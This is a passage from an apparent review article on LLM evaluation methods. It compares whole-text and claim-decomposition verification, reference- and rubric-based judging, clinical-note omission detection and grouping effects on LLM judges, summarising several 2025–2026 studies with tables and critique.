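Hu and colleagues tried to explain the conflict. They used four datasets whose texts varied widely in length: WiCE sentences (34 tokens on average), political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (36), ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions from FELM (67) and Bing Chat responses (352). They had GPT-4o-mini split each text three times, once with each of the prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE. The verifiers were AlignScore (a small model from 2023), a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. In the whole-text condition, they used the full text as the search query and gave it to the verifier undivided. In the split condition, they ran a separate search for each claim, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores exceeded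 0.5.

On WiCE, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 80.0 on whole sentences and between 71.1 and 76.8 on split ones, depending on the prompt. Accuracy fell even though the WiCE labels favour splitting, since annotators labelled the separate claims and a sentence counts as supported only if all its claims are. AlignScore scored 54.8 on whole sentences. Two of the three prompts raised this to about 56 or 57, while VeriScore's prompt lowered it to 52.2.

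Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. They repeated the experiment using a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to split the texts. The table counts the combinations of dataset and prompt in which splitting raised balanced accuracy. GPT-4o-mini has fewer combinations because it was not used to verify WiCE.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy on whole texts | Splitting by GPT-4o-mini helped | Splitting by Llama helped |
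|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 50.2 to 54.8 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| MiniCheck | 52.2 to 80.0 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 to 65.3 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The pattern is clear with GPT-4o-mini as extractor, but AlignScore's advantage mostly disappears with Llama. AlignScore was also close to chance on whole texts, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Many of the changes are small given the size of the datasets. With FELM's 184 answers, a single balanced accuracy of 65 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than most of the gains on that dataset.

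The measured effect of splitting also depends on the metric. On FELM, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 score from 48 to about 68 but changed its balanced accuracy by at most about two points. F1 rose because MiniCheck accepted more answers, and a verifier that accepted every answer in that dataset would have had an F1 of 70.

Something similar happened on a larger scale with the Bing Chat responses, which FActScore's prompt split into 58 claims on average. The shares below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

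| Verifier | Text | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Whole | 23% | 19% |
| MiniCheck | Split | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Split | 17% | 18% |

MiniCheck rejected most responses when it checked them whole and accepted most when they were split into claims. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. With or without splitting, neither verifier distinguished good responses from bad ones much better than chance.

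The harmonic mean is a likely cause. Suppose a response has 58 claims and the verifier scores every claim it accepts at 0.95. If it scores each rejected claim at 0.1, the response can contain six rejected claims and still pass. If it scores them at 0.001, one rejected claim makes the response fail. Two verifiers that accept and reject the same claims could therefore reach different verdicts on almost every response. Some of the loss that Hu and colleagues attribute to splitting may come from the aggregation rule and its fixed threshold. Choosing a threshold for each verifier on separate data would have shown how much.

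### Longer and shorter texts

If splitting helps by making each judgment simpler, it should help more with complicated texts. Hu and colleagues first tested this by adding, before each WiCE sentence, the sentences that precede it in the Wikipedia article. MiniCheck's score on whole texts dropped from 80.0 to 55.5, and the three splitting methods now scored higher, from 55.6 to 56.5.

That is weak support, partly because the margins are a point or less. The researchers also kept the old label for each lengthened text, although it covered only the last sentence. If the evidence didn't support one of the added sentences, a verifier that correctly rejected the text could be marked wrong.

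The opposite test is more convincing. The researchers cut the FELM answers into short statements and labeled each one separately. Two of the three splitting methods had scored about two points higher than the whole-text verdict on the full answers, but all three scored one to three points lower than it on the short statements.

In the most detailed test, they took single-sentence claims from Bing Chat responses and joined them into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences. GPT-4o then had to split each text into an exact number of claims. The table shows the F1 score for some of the lengths.

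| Sentences in the text | No splitting | Best result | Nine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 (no splitting) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 (three claims) | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four claims) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six claims) | 0.62 |

Moderate splitting helped with the longer texts, but further splitting erased the gain. The best number of claims was generally no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore's extractor usually produces several claims per sentence, so by this measure it splits too finely for a pass-or-fail verdict. The test somewhat exaggerates the harm from fine splitting, because a model that has to produce nine claims from one simple sentence must repeat itself or invent distinctions.

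Splitting lowered scores, however, when the complexity came from linking facts across several sources. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, tested MiniCheck on such claims and supplied the correct evidence. On average over five test sets, it scored 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 on split ones, where every part had to pass. On the HoVer dataset, splitting lowered the score by 4 points for claims that link two pieces of evidence, 10 for three and 14 for four.

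The two findings may be compatible. Hu and colleagues lengthened their texts by adding sentences that a reader can mostly check one by one, but splitting a linked claim can lose the connection between its parts. For example, an extractor might split "The garden that Ilse Maren joined in 1931 was founded by a king" into "Ilse Maren joined a garden in 1931" and "A garden was founded by a king", which could both be true while the original is false. More links create more chances for this error, so the number of sentences in a text is a poor guide to whether splitting it will help.

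### What goes wrong during extraction

To see why splitting failed, Hu and colleagues read cases in which checking the whole text gave the right verdict and checking separate claims gave the wrong one. The four types of extraction error named earlier come from these cases.

- **Omission:** One text said that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The extractor produced "Other countries have proved something" and lost the point.
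- **Ambiguity:** One extracted claim was "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", with no sign of which bacterium.
- **Over-decomposition:** One extractor turned a chatbot's opening disclaimer into four separate claims, starting with "I am an AI language model."
- **Alteration:** A false text said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor wrote that they had not, which made every claim true.

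The last example is especially harmful for an evaluation, because the extractor corrected the mistake that the verifier was supposed to find.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for the same errors across all four datasets. FActScore's prompt led to far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's prompt, which keeps only verifiable claims, led to more omissions. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's assessment 83% of the time in a sample of 100 lists. Other researchers have measured the quality of extracted claims without looking at the final verdict.

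Hu and colleagues repaired much of the damage by having a model check each list for the four types of error and rewrite the list where necessary. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier.

| Dataset | Prompt | Whole text | Split | Split after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements | VeriScore | 58.4 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| Political statements | FActScore | 58.4 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| FELM | VeriScore | 65.3 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
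| FELM | FActScore | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Bing Chat | VeriScore | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Bing Chat | FActScore | 54.6 | 49.9 | 56.7 |

After the review, splitting beat the whole-text verdict in all six rows, even though GPT-4o-mini was one of the stronger verifiers. The margins are at most three points, but they suggest that poor extraction causes much of the loss seen with strong verifiers. Both large gains came with FActScore's prompt, which had produced the longest lists of claims. The review prompt also allowed the model to keep a text whole if it was already clear enough, so some of the gain may come from splitting less.

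### The trade-off as a formula

Hu and colleagues summarise their explanation in two equations. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k_o, and its claims have a lower average complexity k_d. For a whole text, e_r is the chance that retrieval brings in misleading material. For a split text, E_r is the same risk accumulated over all the searches, and E_d is the chance of an extraction error. Then

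accuracy on the whole text = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r),

accuracy after splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r).

Splitting helps when the rise from A(k_o) to A(k_d) outweighs the additional errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that e_r is 5%, E_d is 8% and E_r is 10%. If a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 66%. If a strong verifier is 85% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 75%. With these error rates, a verifier that is more than 87% accurate on whole texts can't gain from splitting, even if it judges every claim perfectly.

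The formula explains why the verifier's strength could matter, but Hu and colleagues say they did not measure E_d or E_r. Without those values, the formula fits any result, because a gain can be attributed to small errors and a loss to large ones.

The formula also has no term for aggregation. A(k_d) is the accuracy of a verdict on one claim, while the left-hand side is the accuracy of a verdict on the whole text. This omission matters because, under a strict rule, even a good verifier can reject most texts that are entirely true, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

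The assumption that splitting makes retrieval worse is also doubtful. A search engine may return poor results for a 350-token response but much better ones for a short claim. Tang and colleagues found splitting unnecessary for comparing a statement with a given document, but thought it might still be necessary for finding the document. Retrieval may also explain why *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) found a benefit from splitting. Its pipeline, which splits texts into claims, detected factual errors better than ChatGPT did with or without retrieved evidence, and better than GPT-4 did without it. However, ChatGPT's evidence came from a separate search of Wikipedia, so the comparison was uneven. Most of the pipeline's errors came from retrieval.

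### Matching the evidence to each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, took retrieval out of the comparison. They started with 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, each with news articles published within two days of the event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the shortest set of sentences that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The researchers left out rumours whose own label was "unverified", leaving about 274.

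The model received the evidence in one of two forms. With matched evidence, each claim came with the sentences that an annotator had marked for it. With repeated evidence, each claim came with all the evidence for the rumour, so the same block of text appeared after every claim. The claims had gold labels from the annotators, labels predicted by Qwen3-14B, or no labels. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

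| Input | Evidence | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour | All, once | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Claims without labels | Repeated | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Claims without labels | Matched | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Claims with gold labels | Repeated | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Claims with gold labels | Matched | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Claims with predicted labels | Repeated | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Claims with predicted labels | Matched | 0.596 | 0.643 |

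With gold labels and evidence matched to each claim, checking claims separately raised F1 by 0.063 over checking the whole rumour, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the same evidence was repeated for every claim, the gain was 0.023 and could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if each claim has its own evidence and reliable labels.

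The results without labels complicate the first half of that conclusion, because matched evidence alone produced a lower F1 than the whole rumour did. The evidence helped only when combined with labels, and annotators had chosen the sentences because they justified those labels. A working system would have neither the gold labels nor the hand-picked sentences. The second-best F1 in the table, 0.596, came from predicted labels but still relied on hand-picked sentences.

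Apart from how well the evidence matches, the two forms also differ in prompt length and format. Repeating the evidence made the prompts much longer. The researchers allowed up to 40,960 tokens, compared with 16,384 for matched evidence, and cut off anything beyond the limit. The published prompt for matched evidence has a marked place for the labels, while the one for repeated evidence mentions labels but has no place for them. Either difference could have made the labels less useful when the evidence was repeated.

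The drop to 0.434 needs similar caution. A balanced accuracy of 0.441 is worse than guessing. Yet with the same repeated evidence, adding gold labels changed F1 by less than 0.01, so the model seems to have made little use of them. It is odd, then, that wrong labels did so much harm. Sampling may partly explain this. Akhter and colleagues describe the gold-label results as covering the full dataset, while the predicted labels come from a test set of 240 claims. The published percentages imply that this test set contains 55 rumours with a true or false label, only 16 of them false. If so, the scores of 0.627 and 0.434 come from different sets of rumours, and a few verdicts could account for much of the difference.

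Two further tests used larger fact-checking collections that lack hand-matched evidence, so the model received claims with repeated evidence and no labels. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 statements from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects. It fell from 0.737 to 0.725 on 163 statements about COVID, a drop that could be chance. The same treatment had slightly raised F1 on the Twitter rumours.

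The paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss of balanced accuracy on MMM-Fact. The text gives 0.052 and the results table gives 0.038, but the averages in that table differ by 0.033. For the COVID statements, the table gives a loss of 0.033, but its averages differ by only 0.003. All these figures show a loss, but the size of the loss on each dataset is uncertain.

### Why correct labels were not enough

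F1 reached only 0.627 even when every claim was labeled correctly. It should have been close to 1 if judging the claims were the only difficulty in fact-checking a split text.

An example from Akhter and colleagues shows one reason. A tweet reported that a Germanwings jet with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. News articles reported 150 people on board (144 passengers and six crew), so the annotators labelled the claim about 148 people false and the other three claims true. The tweet as a whole is labelled "true" because its main point was right. A rule that requires every claim to be true would mislabel this tweet, but a rule that allows one false claim in four would accept other rumours whose single false claim is the important one.

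Correct labels on the claims therefore don't determine the label of the rumour. The model also has to judge which claims are important, and Akhter and colleagues prompted it to do so. They also told it not to trust the labels blindly, which is sensible for predicted labels but limits how much gold labels can help. About a third of the claims had the gold label "unverified", which doesn't indicate whether the rumour is true. Akhter and colleagues left fixed aggregation rules for future work, but applying a few to the gold labels would have shown how much of the remaining error came from the labels and how much from the model.

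This limit matters less when the score is a ratio, as in FActScore, because the evaluator wants the share of correct claims, not a verdict on the main point. It matters a great deal for a monitor that has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

### Abstention and verifier size

Akhter and colleagues also compared labels predicted by Qwen3-14B with labels predicted by a small graph neural network that they trained on their own data. The network, which processes the links between tweets and articles, was clearly worse at labelling claims, with an F1 of 0.46 against Qwen's 0.57. With matched evidence, however, the final scores for the rumours were almost the same, at 0.584 and 0.596.

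The researchers attribute this result to the network abstaining more often, since a missing answer misleads the final step less than a wrong one. The network labelled 35% of the claims "unverified", against 16% for Qwen. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary abstention by itself, and the network's final score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Abstaining more also made the network less useful as a monitor, which is meant to find false claims. It recognised only 4% of them, against 31% for Qwen.

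In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) show how much the value of abstaining depends on what happens to the claim afterwards. They gave several open models the same evidence for 300 real-world claims, without splitting the claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while a judge from the same family with 27 billion parameters was right on 156. The larger judge abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

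They also tested a more cautious procedure, in which two model calls quote evidence, a third checks the quotations and a program derives the verdict. It abstained on almost half of the claims and was right on 153 to 164. They then combined the two methods, using the procedure's verdict where it reached one and the 9-billion-parameter judge's verdict otherwise. The combination was right on 195 claims. Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the same judge did equally well, with 196, at a similar cost.

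The larger judge's result suggests that size is a poor measure of a verifier's strength, but it doesn't test whether strong verifiers lose from splitting. The evidence for that still comes mainly from older models. In Zheng and Lee's experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 77.0 on whole claims, while FActScore's splitting method averaged 68.7. They also noticed that GPT-4o, when asked to reason step by step, goes through the key facts of a claim one at a time within a single reply. A model that does this gets some of the benefit of splitting without a separate extraction step, and without losing the connections between the facts. The newest verifier in any of these comparisons of whole and split texts is Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, so the comparisons don't show whether a frontier model of late 2026 would gain or lose from splitting.

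## Judging experiments with a reference answer or a rubric

Fact-checking looks for evidence about the claims in the text under test. A reference answer or a rubric specifies what a good answer should contain. The evaluator can then split either the answer or the reference into claims, and this choice determines which errors the judge can find.

Suppose an exam asks about the life of Ilse Maren, the reference answer contains ten facts, and a student writes only that she was a Danish botanist. Splitting the student's answer produces two claims that the reference supports, so precision is 2/2. That score doesn't reflect the eight missing facts, because the judge checks only claims that appear in the answer. Splitting the reference instead produces ten facts to look for, of which the judge finds two. This correctly measures recall as 2/10, but it ignores anything the answer adds. If the student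 had also credited Maren with a Nobel Prize, the judge wouldn't check that claim, because it isn't one of the ten facts.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both kinds of splitting with a holistic judge. All four prompts give the judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer in a single call, and ask for one label: supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt tells the judge to split the candidate answer into claims and check each against the reference. Another tells it to split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate answer covers each one, and a third tells it to do both. The holistic prompt gives the judge a short rubric that includes correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and tells it not to list claims.

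Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and prepared two candidate answers per question, giving 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". For TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with a misconception, the other candidate was an incorrect answer labelled "unsupported". For ASQA, which contains ambiguous questions with a different answer for each reading, and QAMPARI, which contains questions whose answer is a list, Zhang built the other candidate from the first half of the correct answers and labelled it "partially supported". The judges accepted at least 94% of the exact copies under every prompt, so the differences come mainly from the other candidates.

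| Dataset | What the judge splits | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Answer | 77.75 | 56.50 | 55.00 | 71.50 |
| ASQA | Nothing (holistic) | 85.00 | 72.00 | 69.75 | 81.00 |
| ASQA | Reference | 97.50 | 93.25 | 86.75 | not run |
| ASQA | Both | 90.00 | 80.25 | 75.50 | not run |
| QAMPARI | Answer | 97.50 | 92.75 | 95.25 | 96.25 |
| QAMPARI | Nothing (holistic) | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 | 99.50 |
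| QAMPARI | Reference | 99.50 | 99.50 | 99.75 | not run |
| QAMPARI | Both | 98.25 | 98.75 | 99.25 | not run |
| TruthfulQA | Answer | 97.50 | 97.75 | 96.25 | 97.50 |
| TruthfulQA | Nothing (holistic) | 97.00 | 96.75 | 93.00 | 94.50 |
| TruthfulQA | Reference | 98.50 | 97.25 | 95.50 | not run |
| TruthfulQA | Both | 98.00 | 98.00 | 96.75 | not run |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic prompt, and splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. A judge that called every answer "supported" would score 50%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite did little better when they split the answer. They recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the half answers as partial, compared with 87% and 74.5% when they split the reference.

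One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The candidate answer gives 28 July 1923, and the reference adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. Opus labeled the candidate supported when it split the candidate into claims, but partially supported when it split the reference or used the holistic prompt.

A misconception, by contrast, is in the answer's own text, so a list of the answer's claims will include it. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as the holistic prompt for every judge, although the difference was significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet. On ASQA, splitting both the answer and the reference was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. It also used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic prompt, while splitting the reference alone used 28% to 29% more.

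The comparison is uneven because the holistic prompt mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer does not. On 50 ASQA rows, Zhang also tested a splitting prompt that asks for completeness. Opus still scored lower with that prompt, at 78%, than with three versions of the holistic prompt, at 88% to 94%.

The format of the output may matter more. The holistic prompt has a field for unsupported or missing points, whereas the prompt for splitting the answer has fields only for the answer's own claims. Zhang also ran the holistic instructions with those claim fields. On the same 50 rows, Opus fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, close to the 78% and 58% they scored with the splitting prompt. The differences are only a few rows, but they suggest that a judge overlooks omissions partly because the output has no place to record them.

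All the prompts also ask for the label before the lists. A judge that follows this order chooses a label before it writes out any claims, so the experiment may underestimate how much a list can help.

### When an omission counts as an error

The ASQA labels favor splitting the reference, because Zhang created the partial answers by removing half of each correct answer and this prompt tells the judge to look for such gaps. None of the three datasets contains an answer that covers the whole reference but adds something false, so the experiment doesn't test the main weakness of splitting the reference.

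The ranking also depends on how strictly the labels treat omissions. Zhang labelled 60 of the rows by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them half answers from ASQA. One question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The candidate answer correctly gives 6 December 1865, but the reference answer also covers the amendment's passage earlier that year. Zhang counted the candidate answer as supported because it was correct, though not exhaustive.

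| Judge | Labels | Correct when splitting the answer | Correct with the holistic prompt | Correct when splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

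With the hand-made labels, the order reverses for all three judges. Splitting the answer and using the holistic prompt differ by only one or two rows, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts, so these rows can't show which method people in general would agree with. They do show that an evaluator has to decide whether an omission is an error before choosing which text to split.

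A test on freely written answers gave less clear results. Opus and Sonnet each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the full answers "supported" and shortened versions "partially supported". When the judges split the reference, they accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. Nobody had checked the full answers, and some were probably incomplete. The shortened versions were unreliable too, because 25 of the 100 were the full answer with an extra full stop.

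Each of Zhang's prompts uses a single call, so a judge that writes a poor list still has both full texts in its input. The experiment therefore doesn't measure errors that pass from one call to the next.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did use separate calls in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of clinical notes. AI scribes, programs that draft medical notes from recorded consultations, often leave out things that the doctor and patient discussed. The researchers tested whether a judge that reads the transcript and the note can find such gaps. They prepared a complete note for each of 112 consultations and made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202.

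The researchers measured detection in two ways. The paired score is the chance that a judge scores the flawed copy below the complete note, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice a judge has no complete note to compare with, so they also measured how many flawed notes it flags and how many complete notes it flags by mistake.

Eight holistic designs had paired scores of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The designs differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. The design with the highest paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the designs were also weak on omissions with a judge from another model family.

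Fox and colleagues then built a pipeline that splits the transcript. The first call lists about 39 facts from the transcript without receiving the note, so the note's gaps can't influence the list. An audit removes unsupported and repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The next stage looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further check reviews the facts marked absent. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

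They compared this with a single call with a prompt to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote the prompt, which worked well only when the judge had a large budget for reasoning.

| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
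| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call with listing | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline cost $0.45 per note and the single call $0.046. The single call found more of the flawed notes, but it outputs only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. Listing may not explain the single call's better ranking, though. On a smaller test set, a plain prompt that asked about completeness had almost the same paired score for omissions once it had the same reasoning budget (0.670 against 0.669).

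To find out which part of the pipeline helps, Fox and colleagues gave a holistic judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score. The judge's paired score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, while a simpler version of the pipeline that gives a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. The researchers therefore attribute about a third of the improvement to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts. This split is rough, because the 0.63 comes from one run and the holistic judge's score without the list varied between 0.51 and 0.60.

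The rule that combines the verdicts also made a large difference. On the smaller test set, flagging a note for any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. Averaging the same verdicts into a coverage score caught only 7.6% at the same false alarm rate, because one missing fact among 38 lowers the score by less than 0.03, and complete notes averaged only 0.953. The researchers devised the flagging rule after seeing these verdicts, but it did no worse on the 162 omissions they had not used for this, catching 27.8%.

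### Errors that the new stages add

The pipeline's worst new weakness is in detecting false content. Its paired score for added or altered facts was 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best holistic design, because an invented examination finding matches nothing on a list of facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues advise running a separate judge for false content alongside the pipeline.

The extraction stage can also introduce errors. The researchers used a similar step to build their benchmark, and its first version left serious errors in 19 of 57 lists made from recorded consultations, even after a round of correction. Some of these errors presented garbled audio as confidently stated facts. A later version left serious errors in 4 of the 57 lists. If a false fact reaches the final list, the pipeline can raise an alarm about something nobody mentioned. If the list omits a real fact,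 no later stage will check for it.

The audit's grades of importance are uncertain too. A physician among the authors regraded ten facts that had been graded critical and had triggered alarms. The physician agreed that one was critical at first, and six after reviewing the context, but considered all ten clinically relevant. The grades matter because many good notes leave out less important facts. When the rule also covered facts graded "supporting", the pipeline caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but flagged 35.7% of the complete ones. A cruder pipeline, which checked about 62 unaudited facts and raised an alarm if any was missing, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

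Repetition causes a different failure. In 57 of the flawed notes, the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere, and the pipeline flagged none of these notes. This may not be an error, since the note still contains the fact, but the restatement was usually under a different heading, where a doctor looking for an allergy or a test result might miss it.

The false alarm rate rose sharply on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the pipeline on 261 notes from commercial scribes. An earlier review had confirmed an omission in 87 of them. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the notes in which the review had found nothing. The review may have missed some omissions, so 22.4% is an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Even so, an alarm threshold that works on notes with one planted error may not work on real ones.

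The benchmark may also favour the pipeline, because the researchers created the omissions by listing the transcript's facts and removing one. To address this, they asked the physician to judge ten notes on which the pipeline and the best holistic design disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the physician and the pipeline both come from a company that sells evaluation tools.

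### One criterion per call or all at once

A rubric already splits the evaluation into criteria, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to send them to the judge separately or together. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading framework that uses a separate call for each criterion to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others, and related confusions between criteria. Chen and colleagues include the mutual independence of criteria in their definition of a rubric. Judging the criteria together can undermine that independence even if they are carefully worded, because the judge writes each verdict with the earlier ones in its context.

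Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three language models both ways on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a text and a criterion. They mainly aimed to compare these judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They compared each decision model with the three judges on nine sets of texts, making 27 comparisons per decision model.

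| | One criterion per call | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with Jev: different / similar / inconclusive | 8 / 8 / 11 | 7 / 9 / 11 |
| Comparisons with the Decider: different / similar / inconclusive | 13 / 5 / 9 | 14 / 5 / 8 |
| Cost of GPT-5.6 Luna, as a multiple of Jev's | 29 | 16 |
| Cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325 | 182 |
| Cost of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66 | 54 |

Judging the whole rubric in one call instead of using separate calls barely changed the counts and cut the judges' costs by 18% to 45%. Separate calls also didn't remove shared mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with joint calls.

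These counts measure the effect of joint judging only indirectly. A judge could gain accuracy on one set of texts and lose it on another without changing the totals, and many individual verdicts could change without affecting accuracy. The whole-rubric runs were also done eight days after the others, under model names that don't specify a fixed version. For DeepSeek, a different mix of providers handled the requests. A model update or a change of provider could have hidden an effect of joint judging or been mistaken for one.

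Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured the accuracy of the verdicts directly and found that judging all criteria in one call lowered it in seven of eight settings. It also made the verdicts less repeatable in seven. The settings combined two small open judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, with answers from two other models on medical and scientific questions.

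The smaller judge became more lenient, accepting more of the criteria that an answer met but also more of those it did not meet. The increase was larger for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric than for those near the end, so a criterion's position affected its verdict. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The gold labels in this experiment are the majority verdicts of three larger models, so "accuracy" means agreement with those models rather than with people.

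The two results are compatible if stronger judges are better at keeping criteria separate. The smaller changes in GPT-OSS-20B give some support to this, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the judge's size. Zhang and colleagues could also detect changes in single verdicts that the other study's counts would not show.

### How verdicts can change without changing accuracy

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, show how large such hidden changes can be. They had models judge 25 unrelated items per prompt, such as social-media comments to check for harm or short student answers to grade. They then regrouped the same 2,000 items at random and compared the verdicts. For five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, regrouping changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on these two tasks. Trivial changes, such as renaming item labels or rewording the instructions, altered at most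 8.4%. Yet AUROC, which measures how well scores separate positive from negative cases, was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher than when the models judged each item alone.

Accuracy can stay the same because new errors can replace old ones. Suppose that a judge makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions in each of two groupings:

| | Right in grouping B | Wrong in grouping B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in grouping A | 625 | 75 |
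| Wrong in grouping A | 75 | 225 |

Accuracy is 70% in both groupings, but 150 decisions, or 15%, have changed. In general, the share of changed decisions is

e_A + e_B − 2e_AB,

where e_A and e_B are the error rates in the two groupings and e_AB is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both. If both error rates are 30%, the share of changed decisions can be anything from 0% to 60%.

Small shifts in a score can also change many decisions, because some items are close to the pass mark. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, the share of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance that the grouping adds. If half the items pass, a grouping that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. The loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to the variance itself, so it stays small.

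AUROC also doesn't measure a shift that moves all the scores in the same direction. The model Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in groups, but its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835.

Most of the effect came from the order of the other items and the item's own position, and a smaller part came from the choice of items in the group. To find the cause, the researchers edited the text the model had already produced. Replacing only its earlier verdicts with those from another group changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%.

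Repeating the judgments and taking a majority vote helped only partly. After votes over nine orders, 52% to 60% of the changes between groups remained. The majority from fifteen random groupings disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. When the two disagreed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so the verdict on the item alone can't be assumed correct.

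Larger models were affected slightly less. Regrouping changed 6% to 15% of the decisions for four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For the five smaller models, it changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions on an easy task, rating reviews as positive or not.

### Effects on a score summed over criteria

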